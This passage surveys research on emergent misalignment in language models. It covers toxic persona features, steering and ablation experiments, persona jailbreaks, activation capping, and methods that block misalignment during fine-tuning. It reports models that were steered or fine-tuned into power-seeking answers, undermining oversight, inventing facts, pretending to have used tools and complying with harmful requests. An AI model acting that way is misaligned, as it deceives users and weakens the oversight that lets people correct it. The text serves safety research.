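Wang and colleagues call the most effective of the ten features in GPT-4o the *toxic persona*. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds most to offensive passages and jailbreaks, especially jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without moral limits. The feature's peak activity separates these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

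Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned on ordinary questions without any fine-tuning. Its response to a prompt offering one wish was a request for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Wang and colleagues describe the style as that of a comically evil character. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in models that fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice had made misaligned. In either direction, Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

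The toxic persona feature is also useful for measuring misalignment. The rise in its activity after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the main set from every aligned one. In models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The activations reflected a small rise in misalignment that the score's strict cutoff had hidden. After training on correct health advice had almost eliminated misaligned answers from the insecure-code model, its toxic persona activity had fallen but was still above its original level.

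Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. One activates on satirical bad advice, another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, and others on understatement and scathing reviews. All ten could also reduce misalignment when steered negatively.

### A replication on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. As a control, they compared each misaligned model with a second copy trained on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or computer security), rather than with the original model. This cancels out changes that come from training on any text in that field.

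They picked about 30 candidates per model from the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, based on descriptions of what activates each feature. They steered the aligned models with each candidate, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. As a control, they steered with 50 random features per model from the same pool of shifted features.

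| Model | Candidates that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Average best rate, chosen features | Average best rate, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The 62% for Gemma 3 is well above the 35% that fine-tuning produced in that model. The responsible feature resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona and is most active on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. The results for random features show that steering alone rarely causes coherent misalignment, even with features that fine-tuning had shifted. However, the control averages cover only the three smaller models, so the most striking result has no matching comparison.

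Steering also reduced misalignment, sometimes through features with little obvious connection to evil. Negative steering on a Gemma 2 feature for grandiose declarations of power brought the misalignment rate close to 1% in all three fields. Positive steering on another Gemma 2 feature, for polite expressions of uncertainty, cut the rate after medical training from 27.5% to 1.3%. In Llama, steering a feature that is active when the model describes its role as an assistant cut that rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. Vetter and colleagues report that misalignment was hardest to remove after security training.

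### The assistant direction

If strengthening the assistant's usual role reduces misalignment, the shared disposition might be a loss of the ordinary assistant character rather than the presence of a bad one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures this loss. They had three open models play 275 roles, from *consultant* to *ghost*, with 1,200 answers per role, and averaged the activations for each role. The role averages differed most along a direction running from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default character was close to the evaluators' end.

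The *assistant direction* is the model's average activation when it responds as its ordinary self, minus its average activation across the roles it fully played. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. For example, when a system prompt cast Qwen 3 32B as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally gave its own. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering led to mystical or theatrical prose.

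Steering towards the assistant made the models much harder to jailbreak with a persona, a technique that otherwise succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. To limit the effect on ordinary answers, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which changes an activation only when its amount along the direction falls below a threshold τ (tau):

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (1, 2, 5), so that the amount along v is 2.2. A threshold of 2 leaves h unchanged, but with a threshold of 3 the formula adds 0.8v, which gives (1.48, 2.64, 5) and raises the amount to 3. Capping eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The thresholds may need recalibrating for each language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that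 values set in English do not transfer.

This direction seems to control how open the model is to other characters, but not which character it becomes. Steering away from the assistant made jailbreaks only slightly more successful. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role, measured its position along the direction and then asked it a harmful question. Distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), but the roles *angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, and *demon* led to more harmful answers.

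A model's position along this direction also changes within a conversation. Coding and writing requests kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The user's latest message alone predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position. If a disposition behind bad behavior depends on this direction, then it also depends partly on the conversation, which fits the finding that misalignment can appear and disappear with a cue.

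### What steering in both directions establishes

Activating the toxic persona in the original GPT-4o produces malicious answers to unrelated questions. This shows that the direction has causal effects and is not only a sign that a model has become misaligned. It also shows that the model could already behave this way before anyone fine-tuned it, so fine-tuning on bad advice does not need to teach malice from scratch.

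Subtracting a feature may counteract misalignment that arose in another way, just as opening a window cools a room that a stove has heated. So a reduction in misalignment doesn't show that fine-tuning works through the same direction. Polite uncertainty is a likely example, since few people would say that fine-tuning on bad medical advice causes misalignment mainly by making a model less polite.

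Some of Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning and steering cause misalignment by different routes. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment when steered did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had worked mainly through those features, subtracting them should have removed most of the misalignment. How much a feature's activation rose after fine-tuning also did not predict how much misalignment it caused when steered.

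In another experiment, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on web documents that strongly activated the misalignment features. This raised the feature's activity for 21 of 23 features, but neither the original documents nor tidied versions of them produced coherent misalignment. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did produce it, at rates of up to 10.8%. A rise in one of these features after training is therefore not enough by itself to produce coherent misalignment, although the rise from the documents may have been too small, and models trained on the originals often produced text closer to web pages than to answers.

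Wang and colleagues have better evidence that fine-tuning uses the toxic persona. They measured how well GPT-4o predicted the training answers before any fine-tuning, with and without steering. Steering towards the toxic persona improved its predictions on every dataset of incorrect advice and worsened them on almost every dataset of correct advice. Since training favors changes that improve these predictions, it would tend to strengthen the toxic persona feature. But other changes could also improve the predictions, so showing that fine-tuning depends on this one requires blocking it during training.

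Changing several behaviors by steering along one direction doesn't show that they come from a single disposition. Suppose deception has the direction (1, 0, 0) and cruelty the direction (0, 1, 0), and the two are unconnected. Steering along (0.7, 0.7, 0) raises both, so a researcher who had found only this combined direction might mistake it for a common cause. Such an intervention is called fat-handed because it changes several causes at once, and fine-tuning can have the same problem. A direction computed as a difference of average activations is especially prone to this because it can pick up unrelated traits such as length and warmth. A sparse autoencoder should separate the traits better, though its features may not be the simplest components.

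Steering with any of ten features produced bad behavior in GPT-4o, but this does not settle whether the behaviors have a common cause either, since all ten features might feed one disposition later in the model. If they did, steering with any of them should raise the various bad behaviors in the same proportions, and it did not. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did increase factual errors. If the first result means that factual errors have a loading of zero on the shared disposition, that disposition cannot explain the second.

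A direct effect might explain this mismatch, because a sarcastic answer often states something false on purpose. The results on deception are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues tested whether steering GPT-4o made it pretend to have used tools, undermine oversight or invent facts. Steering with the toxic persona made it undermine oversight and invent facts more often, but not pretend to have used tools. Steering with a separate feature, which is most active on conversations in which one character lies to another, increased all three behaviors. A single cause could produce these results only if the toxic persona's effect on pretending to use tools was too small to detect, or if the deception feature also affected that behavior directly.

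The fine-tuned models differed in their active features as well as in their mixtures of misbehavior. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, which fits those models' absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature instead. Steering with a single feature never reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of behavior. The models seem more likely to have different mixtures of several related dispositions than different levels of one, though Wang and colleagues caution that they only partly understand how features relate to behavior.

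### Whether different fine-tunes share a direction

If many kinds of bad training data strengthen the same disposition, the misalignment directions from different fine-tunes should be similar. Researchers measure this with *cosine similarity*, which they calculate by scaling two directions to length one, multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

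Soligo and colleagues found very similar misalignment directions in models misaligned by different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They also reduced misalignment in one model using a direction from another. This is some of the best evidence for a shared disposition, because a direction specific to medical advice should not reduce misalignment in a model trained on something else.

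Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute how general this is. They argue that a model's misalignment on a question depends on how closely the question resembles the training data, and that the datasets commonly used for these comparisons are alike. The medical, financial and extreme sports datasets cover different subjects, but in each a user asks for advice and receives a harmful reply. Li and colleagues added datasets in other formats, including insecure code and versions of the same advice placed inside a computer program.

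| Model | Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art or music | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

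The directions for medical and financial advice are about as similar as Soligo and colleagues found, but those for medical advice and insecure code have almost nothing in common. Format seems to matter more than subject, since putting the medical advice into code lowered its direction's similarity to the original to 0.46.

A low cosine doesn't quite rule out a shared disposition. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length s specific to its dataset. If the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, the cosine is 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.8 when s is 0.5, 0.2 when s is 2, and 0.04 when s is 5. A shared disposition could therefore be present in all the models but hard to see in some of them, because their misaligned answers also differ from their aligned ones in format and style. Conversely, models trained on three sets of advice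 might have similar directions partly because their harmful answers have a similar style.

Li and colleagues also ran a causal test. They trained Olmo on bad medical advice, which made 4.48% of its answers misaligned. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented the same disposition, ablating either should have lowered the rate.

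One possible explanation is that the medical model's activations normally have a negative component along the insecure-code direction. Ablation sets this component to zero, so removing a component of −2, for example, has the same effect as steering by +2. If so, the insecure-code direction could cause misalignment in the medical model even though medical training did not use it. However, the starting rate was low, and the comparison included no random direction to show whether any ablation at that layer would have disturbed the model.

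If a direction measures the disposition, it should also track misalignment within a single model. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of eight standard questions, which barely changed their meaning but altered how misaligned the answers were. Movement along the misalignment direction predicted these changes well in Qwen 3.5 27B (correlation 0.69) but not at all in Gemma 3 27B (−0.06), although both models had the same insecure-code training. The direction is therefore not a very reliable general measure of a disposition.

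Bakman and colleagues also found directions that do not converge, using models trained on answers that were appropriate in context. The models then carried the behavior into contexts where it was harmful. After learning to recommend choosing farm animals by sex, for example, they gave discriminatory answers about people in 29–51% of cases, compared with 1–3% before. The researchers repeated this for privacy and physical safety. The three resulting misalignment directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, and steering with them caused more misaligned answers than steering with a random vector.

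Bakman and colleagues take this as strong evidence that these models did not learn a single "evilness" vector. It less clearly challenges Soligo and colleagues, because the bad behavior mostly stayed within its own domain. At most 2% of answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions were misaligned. Behaviors that do not spread would be expected to have separate causes, and therefore separate directions. These results show that harmful behaviors do not all share one source, but they leave open whether emergent misalignment has a single source.

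In GPT-4o, at least, training on either code or advice made the toxic persona more active, although the insecure-code model had the most unusual combination of active features. This comparison used single features before and after fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues compared whole directions within fine-tuned models, so both results could be right. The fine-tunes may have one internal change in common but differ in most others. Comparing GPT-4o with Olmo cannot confirm this, because the models differ as well as the methods.

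### Shared attention heads

Two models could have similar misalignment directions but compute them in different ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared mechanisms in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They focused on *attention heads*, the units within each layer that bring in information from other tokens.

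For each fine-tune, they took a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then copied the output of each of the 368 attention heads in earlier layers, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand.

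They then replaced the top five heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with the same heads' outputs from the original model. For comparison, they did the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misalignment rate | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
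| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. The heads therefore contribute to misalignment, though much of it remains without them, especially after medical training. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another, this restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones.

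This goes further than comparing directions, because the fine-tunes appear to use some of the same parts in similar ways. But the test used only nine prompts and one small model, and the three fine-tunes had the same starting point and nearly the same training procedure. The medical model also wrote all the example answers that defined the three directions, which may have made the results look more alike. All three datasets consist of advice, where even Li and colleagues would expect similar directions. It would be more informative to run the same search on a model trained on insecure code and see whether the same heads appear.

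## Blocking a direction while the model is being trained

Steering along a persona direction can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning may spread misalignment through a different mechanism. To test this, researchers block the direction during fine-tuning and check whether the misalignment still spreads.

### The logic of a mediation test

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. If exercise improves sleep only by lowering stress, then stress is the mediator, and exercise should not improve sleep if we hold stress fixed. Here the cause is narrow fine-tuning, the effect is spillover, and the proposed mediator is a persona direction, which stands in for the latent disposition η.

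In an earlier example, training on flattery raised η by 1 and also raised flattery directly by 0.4. With loadings of 0.8 for flattery, 0.4 for deception and 0.2 for power-seeking, the three behaviors shifted by 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If we repeat the training but hold η fixed, flattery should shift by 0.4 and the other two behaviors shouldn't change. That 0.4 is the direct effect, which an ordinary training run can't separate from the effect through η.

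| Spillover | Trained behavior | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Survives | The spillover depends on the direction, and the trained behavior has a route of its own. |
| Stops | Disappears | The trained behavior may be one more indicator of the disposition, or the block may have removed something that both need. |
| Continues | Survives | The direction was not the route, or training found a way around the block. |

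Training can adapt to a block. The training examples still reward flattery, so with η fixed, training may strengthen the direct effect so that it raises flattery by 1.0 instead of 0.4. If the model still learns the behavior, this shows that a separate route exists, but not how much of the behavior comes through that route during ordinary training. The experiment also needs a control that blocks a random direction, since removing any part of a model's activations may interfere with learning.

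### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a persona subspace extracted before any fine-tuning. The subspace has four directions at each of three layers. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and projected the subspace out of the activations at every training step. The projection also blocks the gradient along those directions, which is the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

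| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Published misaligned model, unchanged | 27.9% |
| Persona subspace removed after fine-tuning | 17.7% |
| Random subspace removed after fine-tuning | 28.2% |

The misalignment rate was zero on all 83 groups of test questions, and the answers became more coherent. After a second pass through the training data, the rate was 0.024%, against 25.3% without the projection. Training on extreme sports advice gave the same result as training on financial advice. The subspace overlaps considerably with the model's assistant direction, so Nadaf also tested a version with that overlap removed, and the misalignment rate was still zero.

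Nadaf also tried the opposite intervention, adding the subspace's main direction to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. As the added amount rose from 10% to 30% of the activations' typical size, the misalignment rate rose from zero to 45.4%, higher than fine-tuning had produced. Over this range, at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent, and a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment. But at 50%, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent.

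But the projection also eliminated the trained behavior. The model gave bad financial advice in 90.2% of scored answers after ordinary fine-tuning, and in none when the subspace was removed during training. Nadaf had decided beforehand that the intervention should reduce the trained behavior by no more than five percentage points, and reports this result as a clear failure.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that bad financial advice is one more indicator of a general disposition, partly because of how Nadaf measured the trained behavior. The judge's alignment score determined both whether an answer about finance counted as bad advice and whether an answer about something else counted as misaligned, so anything that raised alignment scores everywhere would lower both rates. A benign fine-tune kept its trained behavior under the same projection, but Nadaf points out that the scoring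 guaranteed this.

The subspace came from the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers described earlier, and finance was one of the four subjects that Nadaf used. It therefore represented something very close to the trained behavior, so it isn't surprising that a model without access to it failed to learn reckless financial advice, whether or not a general disposition exists.

Nadaf gives several other caveats. The projection may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, and the projected model was not tested for that ability. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but probably carried much less of the model's ordinary activity, so the comparison doesn't show that every heavily used subspace would be harmless to remove. All the results come from one 14-billion-weight model and one fine-tuning method, LoRA. Nadaf extracted the persona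 subspace from a model that already had assistant training, so it is unclear whether the subspace came from pretraining.

### Why timing and location matter

Removing the persona subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace may be necessary for misalignment to develop, but not the only way a fine-tuned model expresses it. Alternatively, projecting it out may be less effective once training is over. Nadaf's data are consistent with both explanations.

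Other experiments removed more misalignment by ablating directions after training. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post on the 2025 research that found similar directions across datasets, reports that ablating directions layer by layer cut misalignment from 11.25% to zero, and ablating a single direction cut it to 1%. Those directions came from a fine-tuned model's own misaligned answers, whereas Nadaf's came from the original model. A direction found after training can include whatever that training added, so removing it should be more effective, but it is weaker evidence that a disposition existed beforehand.

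The effect of a block also depends on where researchers apply it. When Nadaf projected the same subspace out of the weight updates instead of the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the projection, and the model kept the trained behavior. The activation experiment, however, indicated that training produced misalignment through this subspace. One possible explanation is that a weight update can raise a direction in the activations without pointing along it, for instance by changing a signal that later layers convert into that direction. A block with no effect is therefore weak evidence against a direction unless the researchers confirm that they held activity along it fixed.

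### Blocks that spare the trained behavior

In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers first fine-tune a model normally. They then use principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to find directions that represent the unwanted concept. They repeat the fine-tuning from the original model with those directions projected out, and test the resulting model without the projection. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method cut misalignment after insecure-code training about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

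Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version with a single persona direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and projected the direction out at each step. Of the coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control.

This is a better test of separate routes than Nadaf's, because the security of a piece of code doesn't depend on the judge's alignment score. Most of the coding behavior survived, while the spillover fell by more than half. Some misalignment remained, so the single direction probably didn't account for all of it. But the misalignment rates were low to begin with, and each condition had only one training run.

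Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found a similar separation for bad advice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause and reduce misalignment when steered, and added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_train + w · L_block

L_train is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and w sets the strength of the penalty. L_block sums the squared amounts by which the selected features have moved in the harmful direction, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. Features that haven't moved, or have moved the other way, add nothing. The penalty discourages increases in the disposition but, unlike projection, leaves the model's normal use of the features intact.

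Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice raised misalignment from zero to 40%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the features they found with financial advice to constrain training on other datasets. Averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the trained bad behavior became only about 4% less common. Penalizing random features did not have this effect.

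Blocking features found with financial advice also prevented misalignment after training on other subjects, as we would expect if the subjects share a route. The models still gave bad advice in the domain they were trained on, so that advice doesn't seem to require the route, which challenges the simplest interpretation of Nadaf's result. The two studies used different models and methods. It may be important that blocking only prevented an increase, while Nadaf's projection removed a whole subspace, including whatever amount of it the original model used.

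However, the misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the penalty in place. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one did not prevent this. Replacing the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment, so the signal causing it was already present at that layer. A new search found other features at the same layer that could cause misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the misalignment rate lower for longer. Nadaf cites a similar failure by Runjin Chen and colleagues, in which penalizing a trait direction during training led the model to represent the trait along other directions.

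This rerouting means that a direction and a disposition are different things. If one disposition can use many directions, blocking a few of them will only delay it. But the later misalignment might also come from a different cause that the original features never represented. To check, researchers could score several behaviors separately before and after the misalignment returns. Finding the same mixture of behaviors would favor the explanation that one disposition is now using other directions.

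### Adding and subtracting during training

Projection removes a direction from the activations, whereas steering shifts them along it, and the two can have opposite effects during training. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical advice and subtracted the persona direction from the activations throughout training. Averaged over three runs, the misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

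A toy example shows why. Suppose the untouched model has an amount of 1 along the direction, and the harmful training answers become most probable when the amount is 3. Training changes the weights until the total amount, including whatever the researchers have added or subtracted, reaches 3. The researchers then stop adding or subtracting and test the model.

| During training | Amount before learning | Change that training makes | Amount at test time |
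|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Subtract 4 | −3 | +6 | 7 |
| Add 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 4 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Project out | 0 | None | About 1 |

Subtracting the direction makes the training data harder to fit, so training strengthens the direction to compensate, and the extra strength remains when the subtraction ends. Projection keeps the amount of the direction at zero however the weights change, so strengthening the direction would not improve the fit. Training can still fit the data through other directions, which may be how rerouting starts. Real models are not this simple, but a larger subtraction did cause more misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, as the example predicts.

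Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a persona direction may help with covertly harmful data, such as insecure code, but backfire with openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. However, in the two experiments described here, they used projection for the code and subtraction for the medical advice, so the difference could come from the type of intervention. Nadaf's projection worked on bad financial advice, which is also openly harmful. That makes the type of intervention the more likely explanation, although the two studies used different models and fine-tuning methods.

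Subtraction doesn't hold the direction fixed, so it is not a mediation test. The result is still evidence that training on medical advice uses the persona direction, because random vectors caused no such compensation.

*Preventative steering*, a method from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, uses the same effect. Researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they train the model on data that shows the trait, and remove it afterwards. The steering makes the data easier to predict, so training changes the weights less.

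Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how preventative steering works by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. The trained model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, but only 33.3 when they added the evil vector during training. Adding a random vector of the same size or a sycophancy vector instead gave almost no protection. Ordinary training pushed the activations further along the evil direction, and adding the evil vector reversed this push. Preventative steering also reduced the trait in a model that already expressed it, which corresponds to adding 4 in the toy example. But the reversed push can't be the whole explanation, because the method still gave some protection when they canceled that part of the signal.

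Preventative steering can also block behaviors it doesn't target. Grant and colleagues also trained the model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters, so it could learn two unrelated habits at once. Without steering, 99.4% of its output was in capitals, but steering at the standard strength reduced this to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals. Capital letters and malice presumably have no common cause, so two behaviors can disappear together under an intervention without sharing a cause.

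### A safety audit of preventative steering

The case for preventative steering has relied on models keeping their general abilities, which is little evidence of how it affects other behaviors. In November 2026, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained three open models on examples of either hallucination (inventing facts) or sycophancy while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests.

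Training on hallucination made the models much more compliant than training on sycophancy did. Adding the hallucination vector reduced this compliance far more than it reduced hallucination.

| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
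| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the fall in compliance happened at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination scores were still above 96%. So the spillover largely stopped while the trained behavior remained. In a mediation test, this would mean that the model can learn to hallucinate without the hallucination vector, and that the vector partly represents something else that affects refusal.

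The experiments did not include a random vector for comparison, so we can't tell whether adding any vector during training would have preserved refusal. Each result also comes from a single run. On another test of unsafe requests, compliance leveled off at roughly 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one, so steering did not restore refusal in general.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. In the larger Qwen model, it rose from 42% to 59% on one test, fell on a second and ended where it started on a third. Some of these differences may be noise, but they are a reason not to treat refusal as a single behavior with one loading.

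### The narrow solution and the general one

Trying to train a model that has only the narrow behavior is a more direct test of whether that behavior can exist without the general disposition. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They added a penalty to the training loss that keeps the model's answers, rather than its activations, close to the original model's outside the training domain.

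The term uses *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p_i and the trained model gives them q_i, a standard form is

KL = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. If the original model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens and the trained model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37. The total loss combines the ordinary loss on bad medical advice with the divergence measured on other subjects. The model can then lower its loss by learning to give bad medical advice, but the loss rises if its answers on other subjects change.

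The method produced narrowly misaligned models. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier forum post on the research, reports that these models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. The narrow solution could be a single steering vector or a LoRA adapter of rank 1 or 32. A steering vector is the same on every prompt, so the model's existing weights must cause it to produce bad advice on medical prompts and have little effect on others.

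Training without the penalty consistently leads to the general solution, and Soligo and colleagues give several reasons. The general solution fits the medical training data better, even when they account for the size of the change to the model. It is also more stable, since perturbing its direction hurts its performance less. When they continued training a narrowly misaligned model without the KL penalty, it became generally misaligned. They also found that the general direction had more influence on the model's predictions on pretraining text, which may be why training can use it so easily.

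These results count against the strictest common-cause model, in which training can change bad medical advice only by changing the general disposition. If that were true, no model could give the bad advice without having the disposition. The results much better fit the looser model, in which training affects the trained behavior directly and the other behaviors through the disposition. Ordinary training seems to change the disposition because that is the easier way to fit the data. So spillover reflects both how the behaviors are connected and which solutions are easier to learn.

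How easy the narrow solution is depends on the behavior and the method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA, but only 0.3% when they updated all the weights. At LoRA ranks of 1, 8, 32 and 64, the rates were 10.4%, 7.4%, 5.1% and 1.3%. They argue that a small adapter can't build a dedicated skill for writing insecure code, so it uses the persona direction as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning can learn the skill itself. At the start of training, steering towards the persona made insecure code easier to predict, but it also made secure code easier to predict, by about 70% as much, so much of the shortcut may have little to do with malice.

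Training on bad medical advice caused misalignment in about 22% of answers even when Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights, so the extra capacity did not prevent the spread. They also note that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o, so a solution that is easy for one model may not be easy for another. Training intensity matters too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, lowering the learning rate eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance in models available only through a company's fine-tuning service.

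The narrowly misaligned models may still have the general disposition and have only learned not to show it outside medicine. The KL penalty compares outputs, so it can't distinguish a model that never acquired the disposition from one that suppresses it on the prompts the penalty covers. Misalignment returned after the penalty ended, which fits both explanations. Researchers could test this by asking the narrow models unrelated questions with medical cues, much as Dubiński and colleagues asked ordinary questions in a code template. If the models gave bad medical advice but answered the unrelated questions harmlessly, this would be good evidence that the narrow behavior and the general disposition are separate.

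## Changing each behavior in turn and measuring all the rest

Training a model on bad medical advice and then testing its other behaviors gives one row of a cross-effect matrix. The matching-products and sign tests need several rows because they compare the effects of different interventions. Two groups measured large matrices in 2026, one by steering 67 behaviors and the other by prompting or training for 24 traits. Neither ran these tests, but their results are the closest so far to the full design.

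### Steering 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues listed 67 things an assistant might do, such as writing concisely, taking initiative or refusing harmful requests. They worked with three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behavior, they found a direction by contrasting prompts that call for the behavior with prompts that suppress it. They steered only with directions that reliably increased the intended behavior, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

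To fill in one entry, M_ij, the researchers steered behavior i at five strengths and collected four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts ranged from coding problems to messages from angry customers and borderline-harmful requests, because a behavior can change only where it has a chance to appear. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to behavior j's score as the steering strength increased. M_ij is the average slope of these lines.

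Suppose the average score for initiative is 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope is 0.1, so initiative rises by 0.4 points over the whole range of four units. Ong and colleagues report this total change because some directions can be steered much more strongly than others before the text degenerates. Rescaling a row this way does not affect the matching-products test, because it multiplies both products by the same number.

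Steering one behavior significantly changed 33% to 50% of the others on average, or about 22 to 33 behaviors. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this control was small and used a single random seed. The side effects therefore depend on the steering direction.

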